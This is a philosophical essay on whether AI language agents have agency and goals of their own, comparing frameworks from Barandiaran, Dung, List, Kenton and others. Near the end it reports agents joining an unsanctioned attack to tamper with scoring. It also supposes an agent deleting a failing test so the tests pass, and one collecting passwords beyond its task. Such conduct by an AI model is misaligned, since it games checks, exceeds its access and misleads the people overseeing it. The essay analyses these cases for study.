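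The charge of passivity has weakened most. The critics who make it describe the model as reactive, driven by its prompt and lacking memory or internal state. They compare it to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains some agency through notes and photographs. They concede that a model can partly escape its reactive nature with additions that developers were making: memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and interaction between several agents. The library's persistent agent has notes, tools and a schedule, and it starts work at times it has set. Somebody had to install it, but that doesn't make it passive, since a bacterium didn't start itself either.

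Barandiaran and Almendros's doubts about performance have not lasted. They warned that small mistakes build up when no human is there to catch them, so that a system following a cake recipe with 98% accuracy might put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step succeeded 98% of the time and no failures were corrected, a 100-step job would go perfectly only about 13% of the time. Agents now complete jobs with hundreds of steps because they correct mistakes after a failed test or an error message. Barandiaran and Almendros also held that a model never notices its mistakes unless someone asks, which is no longer true of an agent that runs its own tests. They could still reply that programmers chose the standard the tests apply.

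Individuality remains a serious objection, because the library's agent doesn't produce the model, computer or electricity it runs on. Memory makes some difference, because the agent writes its notes itself and they shape what it does next. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that an identity can form above the level of metabolism, in a network of habits that sustains itself through action. But the agent doesn't need its notes to keep running. If the library deletes them, the agent will run as well as it did on its first night.

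Tools and memory also do not give a system normativity. If the fines stay wrong, readers lose money and the council gets complaints, but the agent is no worse off. How much this matters depends on whether one accepts normativity as a condition of agency. Franklin and Graesser count thermostats as agents, although thermostats fail this condition too. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that on the older view of the mind as a system that draws inferences from representations, it is difficult to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents. They reject that view because it makes agency too easy to achieve.

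Barandiaran and Almendros propose calling what a machine does an *operation*, what an agent does by its own standards an *action*, and anything either can do a *task*. The task of repairing the fines program is an action when the librarian does it and an operation when the software does. Frankfurt's account doesn't separate the two cases, because the software also corrects its course when something goes wrong. To deny that the software acts, Barandiaran and Almendros have to rely on the fact that it has no body to keep alive, unlike a spider, which must catch flies to survive.

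## Whether an AI system's goals are its own

The library's agent has nothing to lose, but Franklin and Graesser would still say that it was pursuing its own agenda when it worked towards the correct fines the librarian had asked for. They accept goals that somebody else built in.

On this reading the word "own" adds very little, because almost any goal a system pursues would count as its own. At least three readings are stricter. A goal might be a system's own only if the system acquired it by learning, only if the system can examine it and endorse it or give it up, or only if it comes from the system's efforts to keep itself in existence. The table applies all four readings to a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a librarian whom the council has asked to correct the fines, and a language agent with the same task as the librarian.

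| A goal is a system's own if… | Bacterium | Librarian | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| the system pursues it, whoever supplied it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the system acquired it by learning | No: it inherited the goal | Yes | Partly: it learned to complete tasks, but a user supplied this one |
| the system can examine it and endorse it or give it up | No | Usually | Disputed |
| it comes from the system's efforts to keep itself in existence | Yes | Yes, indirectly | No |

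A language agent could learn and reflect a great deal and still fail the test of self-maintenance, which the bacterium passes without reflecting on anything. The tests therefore do not get steadily harder, and a more capable system doesn't automatically have a stronger case that its goals are its own.

Greater autonomy, as most engineers use the word, does not make an AI system's goals its own. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much control the user cedes. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tool to use and when to stop, and at the top it writes and runs new code. The paper illustrates each level with a line of sample code, and even at the top that code starts from a user's request. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship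 between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) compares a self-driving car, which finds its own way, with a remote-controlled car, which needs constant steering. The passenger in the self-driving car still chooses the destination.

### Goals acquired by learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that behaviour is action only if thought governs it, and that this requires learning. Butlin explains the theory with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. The bird pecks at things as it explores, and the red pellets taste good. A connection forms between the visual state and pecking, partly because the state occurs when red pellets are present. In Dretske's view, the state now represents red pellets, and the bird pecks because of what it "thinks" is in front of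 it.

A thermostat has no such history, and neither does the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. An engineer connected the thermostat's internal state to its response, and natural selection did the same for the plant and for a bacterium that inherits its tendency to swim towards sugar.

Dennett asked why learning should matter so much when evolution and design can produce the same relation between surroundings, internal state and behaviour. Butlin admits that it is unsatisfying to answer only that plants and thermostats would count as agents if learning were not required. A better answer is that learning makes a system partly independent of the information it started with, which is close to what Russell and Norvig meant by autonomy.

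Dretske thought that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had written about neural networks that learn. Dretske's claim is even harder to accept now that language models learn to repair code without anyone writing out the rules. Developers can reward working programs, and habits such as running the tests develop during training. Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. An image classifier that learns to label pandas satisfies them without pursuing any goal, so Butlin also requires sensitivity to instrumental value.

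Someone else can still choose the goal that the bird or the agent acquires through its own history. An experimenter who wants the bird to eat red pellets only has to make the red ones tasty, and developers likewise choose what to reward the agent for.

### Goals a system can examine

Formosa and colleagues distinguish basic agency, which they attribute to bacteria, from full autonomy, which they attribute to some mature humans. Fully autonomous agents act on values that are their own and not the result of manipulation or oppression. They can also reflect on those values, adopt or drop goals as a result, and regard themselves as entitled to do so.

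Frankfurt's idea of desires about desires explains part of what makes a goal someone's own. A librarian who wants to be accurate, and is glad to want this, has endorsed that desire. Critics reply that people can sincerely endorse values that an oppressive upbringing gave them, so endorsement may not be enough. Formosa and colleagues also require a real choice. They cite Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who can't be said to direct his own life because he can decide only whether to drink a drop of water now or later.

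The librarian did not come up with the task of correcting the fines but can still adopt it as their own goal, perhaps by deciding that accurate fines are fair to readers. The librarian could also resign or urge the council to abolish fines. If the librarian thinks libraries should not charge fines and corrects them only for the pay, the librarian's own goal is to keep the job, while accurate fines remain the council's goal.

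Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems can do anything similar. In their view, a system can adjust its behaviour after feedback but cannot revise its fundamental values, and a model that writes "I respect myself" does not gain self-respect by writing it. They compare AI systems to people shaped by a strongly oppressive society, because training imposes values that the systems cannot criticise.

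A model's words are poor evidence of whether its goals are its own. Its refusal of a harmful request is not much better. The refusal shows that the user's goal doesn't always prevail, but the model probably refuses because of other values its developers trained into it. Better evidence would be an agent that found a conflict among its goals, resolved it, and then behaved differently on later tasks. Ward knew of no evaluation of this ability in January 2025, so there is little evidence either way, and not enough to flatly deny that an AI system's goals are its own.

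Formosa and colleagues also deny that current AI has basic agency, but their argument for this is weaker. They argue that AI systems stay within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives and cannot adapt to new contexts as a bacterium does. But a language agent gets a new objective with every request, and if it keeps notes, it can use what it recorded about one complaint to handle a later one differently. The bacterium's objective is also preset, because natural selection fixed it, and more rigidly than any prompt fixes an agent's. The contrast therefore has to rest on some other difference between their goals, and the obvious one is that a bacterium dies if it keeps failing to achieve its goal.

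### Goals that come from staying in existence

Barandiaran and colleagues built their account of minimal agency around that difference. They start from an idea they think other definitions share, that of a system "doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in an environment. They spell this out as conditions of individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

The individuality condition excludes boundaries that only an observer draws. A table, pen, paper, computer and lamp make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A living cell, by contrast, produces its own membrane. If an agent's boundary always depended on an observer, that observer would need another observer to draw theirs, and so on without end. The library's agent is more like the workplace, because people can draw its boundary around the model alone or around the model, harness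 and notes together, depending on what they want to explain.

Interactional asymmetry is what separates a person diving into the sea from a person falling off the same cliff. After the first moment the two are in almost the same physical situation, since gravity and the wind dominate both. Energy does not explain the difference, because a gliding bird is acting even though it spends very little. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead at what sets the conditions of the interaction. Let *S* be the state of the agent, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the conditions under which they affect each other:

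dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q

dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q

Δp = H(S), for a limited time, where p is part of Q

In the first two equations, agent and environment affect each other symmetrically. The third breaks the symmetry because the agent's own state changes some of the conditions. The diver's muscle movements change the condition from standing on solid ground to being in free fall. Someone who slips undergoes the same change but doesn't make it.

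By these two conditions alone, a Parkinson's tremor would be an action, since it originates in a distinct living body. But it fails the condition of normativity, because it is not subject to any norm that the person generates. An agent can fail to meet its own norms, unlike a planet, which cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. A bacterium's norms come from its own metabolism and do not depend on an observer. Normativity therefore explains why the tremor is not an action, which Franklin and Graesser's agenda clause left unexplained, and it does not require beliefs or reasons.

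A librarian's interest in fines is harder to explain this way, because correct fines do not keep the librarian's body alive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms to come from society, provided that the individual adopts them, acts on them, and feels some effect of success or failure. Barandiaran and Almendros add that people maintain an identity as well as a body. They use writing their own paper as an example. Someone who identifies as a philosopher struggles to get the lines right, and this immediate goal is part of a network of interests and plans that preserves that identity. A librarian's concern for accurate records can likewise help preserve their identity as a librarian.

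This extension makes it harder to exclude machines on principle. Suppose the library's agent had to earn its running costs by making repairs, and shut down for good when the money ran out. Repairs would then be good for it in roughly the way that sugar is good for a bacterium, although it still would not produce its own parts. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, so their account could allow for such an agent. But the agent might repair the fines program exactly as it does now, so it would be odd to conclude that correct fines became its own goal only once its continued operation depended on making repairs.

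### Whether an origin in training disqualifies a goal

Human goals also have origins. A librarian whose parents insisted on careful accounts did not choose to care about accuracy, but nobody would say the concern still belongs to the parents.

List (2024) similarly argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that nobody would have free will if it required control over everything that shaped their personality, preferences and beliefs. When judges hold someone responsible for breaking a contract, they consider whether the person had ordinary powers of choice and control, and don't require control over all of those influences.

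List sets three conditions for free will. The system must act on states such as beliefs and desires, it must sometimes have alternative courses of action, and those beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. Suppose the library's agent repaired the reminder letters because it aimed to make the tests pass. That aim made the difference if the agent would also have made the repair in similar circumstances with the aim, and would not have made it without the aim. Neither condition depends on where the aim came from.

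One objection is that software may be deterministic, so the agent can do only one thing next. List replies that whether the agent has other options depends on the level of description. The exact state of every circuit may fix the next step, but a description of the agent's goals and information leaves several steps open. Political scientists explain votes at this higher level. They assume that voters can choose between parties, without first settling whether brains are deterministic.

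To avoid attributing free will to every machine, List attributes it only to systems whose behaviour is explained better by treating them as choosing agents than by the alternatives. A thermostat or a basic chess computer doesn't qualify, because a simple rule explains its behaviour at least as well. A complex AI system might qualify, since explaining its behaviour by its low-level operations may be impracticable. On this standard, though, a system could apparently lose its free will because researchers found a simple explanation of how it works. List can avoid this by treating the success of an explanation as evidence of a real capacity, not as what the capacity consists of.

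The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that people initiate and supervise what such machines do, so the machines are not acting on their own. List compares a system waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant rather than absent. List also points to corporations, whose behavior economists routinely explain as choices between options. Even if a company's founders wrote down its purpose, the company can still pursue it after they are gone.

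List's argument is a better reply to Formosa and colleagues on basic agency than on full autonomy, because it does not show that an AI system endorses its goals, and List does not claim that free will is enough for moral responsibility. Formosa and colleagues say that only manipulation, oppression and other undue influence disqualify a goal, not every outside influence.

The comparison between training and oppression is doubtful at the start of training, when a network is a collection of random numbers and has no values to suppress. It fits later training better, because by then the model has tendencies that developers may override. The more serious objection is that the system cannot question what it has learned, but that would be just as serious if the goal had arisen by accident. For Dretske, learning is what makes behaviour the system's own. Anyone who denies that a trained goal is the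 system's own therefore needs a reason beyond its origin in training, such as that the system cannot revise the goal or has nothing at stake.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, requires much less of an agent. In a passage that the philosopher van Lier quotes, Floridi holds that AI has separated the ability to act "from the need to be intelligent, understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". Moritz College of Law's announcement of a more recent Floridi lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes AI systems as acting effectively without intention or genuine reasoning. If this is right, the definition of agency as the capacity to think, plan and act should not include "think".

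In 2004, Floridi and Sanders proposed three criteria for an agent: it interacts with its environment, can act without constant outside direction, and changes its behaviour through experience. A system can meet all three wherever its goals come from. These criteria suit a regulator, who has to deal with the damage a system does whether or not the system understood anything.

The criteria may count too many things as agents. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles meet them without being agents. Franklin and Graesser, who count the parts of their file-maintenance program as agents, might accept the tentacles as agents too. Barandiaran and Almendros object that Floridi's notion of agency does not distinguish reaching for a bicycle from being blown towards it by the wind. Wong includes Floridi among writers who assume that artificial systems can act but do not ask how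 this is possible.

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier disagrees with both halves of Floridi's claim, doubting that language models lack intelligence and questioning whether they are agents. Van Lier would reserve the word "agent" for systems that things can be "up to". It was up to the library's agent, at least in an everyday sense, how to repair the reminder letters, but not whether the library should charge fines.

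### Goals nobody assigned

People who use a chatbot may sense that it wants something they never asked for. In the month-long study *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, 22 adults talked with Day, a chatbot built by the researchers, for about 75 hours over some 192 sessions. Day had a goal for each conversation that was hidden from the participants. When it kept asking how something had made them feel, they saw more intention in it and sometimes felt pushed. When it said it was bored and changed the subject, they thought it was deliberately taking over. One participant said it had "a mind of its own".

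The researchers then interviewed the participants and revealed Day's instructions and goals. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disappointed, as if they had noticed a puppet's strings. The participants had been right that Day had an agenda, but the researchers had written it. The study is therefore good evidence that users can notice goals they did not set, but it doesn't provide evidence that a chatbot forms goals of its own.

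Preferences that emerge in training come closer to being a system's own goals. Developers are unlikely to have individually specified the preferences that *Utility Engineering* measured, so the models probably acquired them as a by-product of training. But these were only stated preferences, not goals that the models had acted on.

Agents that exceed their instructions provide behavioural evidence about whether an AI system's goals are its own. METR and Redwood Research investigated agents that had gone far beyond an assigned test. In August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that the agents' most common reason for joining an unsanctioned attack was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick or tamper with it. If the stated reason was the real one, the agents had adopted a new means rather than a new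 final goal. They wanted to understand the scoring for the sake of their test result, though nobody had asked them to study it.

An AI system may still pursue a different goal from the one people meant it to pursue. If an agent asked to fix a library's billing code deletes a failing test, it has found a new way to make the tests pass but abandoned the goal of charging readers correctly. The most likely explanation is that training rewarded passing tests, so the agent learned to pursue that instead of fixing the code. The goal would then have come from training, without the developers intending it or the agent inventing it.

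A means can also become a goal. An agent that has learned to value gathering passwords for what it leads to may keep gathering them when they no longer help. The librarian could test for this by giving the agent a repair that needs no passwords and offers no score to improve. An agent that gathers passwords only as a means should leave them alone. If it kept collecting them, especially if it neglected the repair to do so, that would be much better evidence of a goal nobody had assigned.

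## Agency as a matter of degree and of point of view

Some researchers prefer to give each system an agency profile, which describes it separately on several dimensions, rather than apply a yes-or-no definition that reduces them to one answer. The library's language agent, for example, can read and change files without help, but philosophers dispute whether it has beliefs, and its goals count as its own on some interpretations but not on others. Two systems can have different profiles without either having more agency overall.

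### Dung's five dimensions

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) proposes five dimensions of agency. The table gives the minimum requirement for each, with Dung's examples of things that meet it.

| Dimension | Minimum requirement | Minimal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking or keeping certain states in many kinds of situation, despite disturbances | All living beings; a chess engine |
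| Autonomy | Starting to behave without anyone setting it off | All animals; a game-playing reinforcement learning agent |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone's mediation | All animals; goal-directed robots |
| Planning | A learned sensitivity to instrumental value | Intelligent animals, such as scrub jays; reinforcement learning agents |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals |

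"Intentionality" here means acting for reasons, not the property of being about something, which Keshet discusses. Dung counts a system as intentional if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them, though less demanding conditions may also be enough. None of the five dimensions requires consciousness.

Each dimension also comes in degrees. A system is more autonomous if it relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer supplied. It has little efficacy if a person supervises and corrects it, and a lot if it acts successfully on the physical world with no human help. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, score high on every dimension except efficacy.

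Goal-directedness is the most basic dimension. A robot that moved at random might start on its own and knock over a vase, but Dung would not call it an agent, because it has no goal. Once a system has some goal, the other four dimensions can vary independently. On Dung's account, we can say that one system has more agency than another only if the first scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

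### Other profiles, and what "think, plan and act" leaves out

Chai and Railton, in a working paper updated in July 2026, describe "agential profiles" made up of seven capacities:

- *representation* of the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it
- *goal-directedness*, or having goals and using resources to achieve them
- *expectation*, or working out how valuable each behaviour is likely to be
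- *decision-making*, or selecting and starting a behaviour
- *planning and self-monitoring*
- *learning* from the difference between what the system expected and what happened
- *autonomy*, or exercising the other six without outside control.

A sponge larva has a low agency profile. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A mechanical example is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts itself when the floor gets dusty. These capacities are less independent of one another than Dung's dimensions, since expectation combines representation with goal-directedness.

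Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Besides autonomy and efficacy, these are *goal complexity*, which is higher when a system can break a goal into more subgoals and balance them, and *generality*, the range of tasks a system can do. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) uses the same dimensions to describe agents built on language models. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that divides agency more finely, treating purpose as just one part of intentionality. The test scores purpose from 0, for purely reactive behaviour, to 4, for self-directed agency across contexts.

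The next table matches the three sets of dimensions to the parts of the definition.

| Part of the definition | Dung | Chai and Railton | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Intentionality | Representation, expectation, decision-making | No separate dimension |
| Planning | Planning | Planning and self-monitoring | Goal complexity |
| Acting | Efficacy | Decision-making, in part | Efficacy |
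| Not in the definition | Goal-directedness, autonomy | Goal-directedness, learning, autonomy | Autonomy, generality |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't include thinking as a dimension of agency because they don't require an agent to have mental states like a person's. A robot, for example, could cross a room without having human-like beliefs about the room.

All three profiles include autonomy, which the definition omits. The definition also omits goals, which is more serious if Dung is right that nothing is an agent without them. Planning presupposes a goal, but the definition does not specify whose goal it is or how firmly the system pursues it. Omitting generality matters less, because a program that plays only Go is not obviously less of an agent than one that also writes poems, though a regulator has good reason to care about the difference.

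### A thermostat, a chat assistant and a language agent

The placements below apply the five dimensions to a thermostat, a chat assistant without tools, and the language agent that repaired the library's fines program. Dung does not score these three systems side by side.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chat assistant | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at most: it restores the temperature after someone opens a window, but a simple rule predicts this just as well | Minimal: assuming that it is trying to answer the user predicts its replies well | Clear: it kept correcting the program until the tests passed |
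| Autonomy | Minimal: it switches the heating on unprompted but learns nothing | None: it waits for a message | Partial: it waits for a request, then takes many steps without another |
| Efficacy | High: it heats a real room without help | None: a person has to carry out its suggestions | Low if the librarian approves each edit, higher if nobody does |
| Planning | None: it has learned nothing about what its actions lead to | Limited: it may prepare later parts of a reply, but keeps nothing after the conversation | Moderate: it takes steps for what they allow later in the job |
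| Intentionality | None: it has no beliefs to reflect on | Disputed: there is some evidence of belief-like states but little of reflection on reasons | Disputed, for the same reasons |

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* provides some further evidence for the language agent's place on goal-directedness. It tested an agent that had to find its way across a grid. The researchers found a rough map of the agent's position and goal inside the model, and the agent's moves broadly fitted that map. The goal was therefore more than a convenient way for an observer to describe the moves.

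By Dung's rule, the language agent has more agency than the chat assistant, since it scores at least as high on every dimension. But it does not have more agency than the thermostat, which scores higher on efficacy. Few people would accept this result, which arises because the efficacy dimension measures how much help a system needs and not how much it can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's version covers both the range of a system's effects and the kind of environment it works in. A thermostat would probably get 3 out of 5 on their scale, as a tightly limited system in a physical environment. They also give 3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, so the thermostat would no longer score higher.

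### What tools change

Dung's remarks about chat models describe earlier systems. Dung writes that ChatGPT starts acting only when prompted, and that unaugmented language models produce only text and so cannot intervene in the world themselves. The second point is still true of a single model call, but not of chat assistants that can search the web or run code.

Tools mainly raise efficacy, because the system can carry out a command instead of suggesting it to someone. They can also raise autonomy if the harness lets the system take many steps between messages. They don't by themselves give the model beliefs or the ability to reflect on its reasons, so its degree of intentionality can stay the same.

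Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores show a similar pattern. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3, 3, 4 and 3. These scores don't isolate the effect of tools, because the two systems also use different models, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit the higher goal complexity to Claude's stronger reasoning. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2. By Dung's rule, Claude with tools has more agency than ChatGPT-3.5, but neither Claude nor the car has more agency than the other.

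Scores from different profiles are not interchangeable, even where the dimensions share a name. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 some efficacy because it can influence what people think and decide, whereas Dung gives such a system none. They would also disagree about one of Chai and Railton's examples, an assistant in smart glasses that guides the wearer through a task, because it affects the world only through the wearer's actions.

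A profile also describes a system as people have set it up, not just the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that adding memory can increase goal complexity, and that putting a model into a service with hundreds of millions of users can greatly increase efficacy. They recommend reassessing a system's profile regularly for each use. The library's agent, for example, would need a new assessment if the council let it edit the live fines program.

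### Agents as systems that would adapt

A profile describes how agents differ but doesn't provide an experiment for identifying them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

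Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p*. Cheese is on the right with probability *q* and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With *p* at 0.75 and *q* at 0.9, the mouse has a 70% chance of reaching the cheese if it heads right and a 30% chance if it heads left. If the experimenters change *q* to 0.1, left becomes the better choice. Left is also better if they keep the cheese mostly on the right but make the ice so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25, because the mouse will then usually slide the opposite way. A mouse that learns of these changes and switches direction is an agent under this definition.

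The same method can separate a goal from a means. If the experimenters make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice. This would show that the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep sending the same signals if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat most reinforcement learning systems the same way. The training process adapts, but the finished policy generally does not, because it is frozen.

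This makes a language agent hard to classify. Its model is frozen too, but its behaviour can change during a job. Suppose the library's editing tool starts adding new lines to the end of a file instead of replacing old ones. The agent can read the file, notice the problem and use a different command. The agent has adapted if "policy" means how it goes about the repair, but not if "policy" means the model's fixed way of turning inputs into outputs. The first meaning is more useful to the library, which needs to know whether the repair will succeed when a tool changes.

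*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* uses this definition to treat agency as a matter of degree. It grades systems on how they generate actions, represent the outcomes, and adapt when those outcomes change. People rank highest on all three because they can imagine what would have happened had they acted differently and can change their whole strategy. The paper describes a language model as adapting to its context but relying on correlations between prompts and responses, which is harsh for a coding agent that can run experiments to find a fault.

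Kenton and colleagues also provide a procedure for finding agents from experiments and prove that it works under certain assumptions. One is that agents always respond in the best possible way, which real systems often don't. The procedure can also mistake a person and a robot that share a goal for a single agent. It might do the same with a librarian and a coding agent that share the goal of correct fines.

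The results also depend on which variables the researchers include. If they left the cheese out of their model but kept the mouse's position, they would conclude from the procedure that the mouse wanted to be on the right.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that all measurements of agency depend on choices like this. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and hold that a system has it only relative to a reference frame. A frame consists of four choices:

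1. where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings
2. which variables to use in deciding whether the system is the source of its actions
3. which goals count as meaningful
4. which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

The choice about goals is necessary because anything with an output can be described as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C might be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

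For example, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18°C and off at 22°C adapts if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rule counts. Someone who uses the stricter definition but counts the designers as part of the system will say that it adapts, since the designers could change the rule. Observers can therefore agree about everything the thermostat does and disagree about whether it adapts only because they have chosen different frames.

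*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective instead of the system, and so no longer objective. That goes too far, because a fact can be relative to a perspective and still be objective. A passenger walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both speeds are facts. It is equally a fact that the thermostat changes its output but not its rule.

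The theory is weaker in its claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose one, though they suggest that it could depend on which frame gives the best predictions. A person's purpose often determines which frame to use. An engineer who wants to know whether a thermostat will work with a new cooler should count only changes in the rule. Abel and colleagues' argument is also purely philosophical so far, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

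### The objection to measuring agency

A more basic objection is that agency does not come in amounts. Timaite and Castelle argue this in *Agents without Agency*, published in the 2025 proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). They argue that calling models more or less agentic turns "difference into magnitude", a phrase from the sociologists Espeland and Stevens. In their view, agency is a relation. People treat something as an agent when they expect it to answer for what it does, and this expectation varies with the observer and the social and legal setting. For example, who has to answer for an accident may change when a driver moves from an ordinary car to a self-driving one built by a large company.

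Timaite and Castelle examined six definitions from the 1990s, including Franklin and Graesser's, and found that only one included an element of accountability. They criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for building on such definitions uncritically. They also suspect that describing models as increasingly agentic suits companies that want to blame the model.

The complaint about amounts does apply to some of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores. They give an efficacy score of 3 both to a tightly limited system in a physical environment and to one with substantial influence that works through people. A machine that can open one valve could therefore get the same score as a chatbot that changes how people vote. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the weightings may need adjusting.

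Defenders of profiles can reply that a profile doesn't need a total, or even numbers. Dung's rule never adds dimensions together, and it often yields no overall ranking. A profile also helps people find the dimension that matters for a particular question. Dung suggests that autonomy, efficacy and planning bear on whether an AI system could seize power, while the ability to reflect on its interests might bear on whether those interests matter morally. Timaite and Castelle themselves use a simple kind of profile when they compare definitions in a grid, marking features such as control, anticipation and obligation as present or absent.

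Social setting can change who is accountable for an agent's actions without changing what the agent can do. Suppose two libraries run identical coding agents, but only one library's council has named an official who must answer for the agent's edits. An engineer investigating an incorrect fine at either library can use a profile of the agent to check whether it could change the file without approval. The profile does not record who has to answer for the fine, so it is not enough on its own to assign blame.

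Timaite and Castelle go further and say that the concept of agency is meaningless without reference to social accountability. This is hard to accept, since it would mean that a cat stalking a bird is not acting. Their view also makes agency depend on how people treat a system, and Dung sets aside research on how people attribute agency because superficial features like appearance influence those attributions so much.
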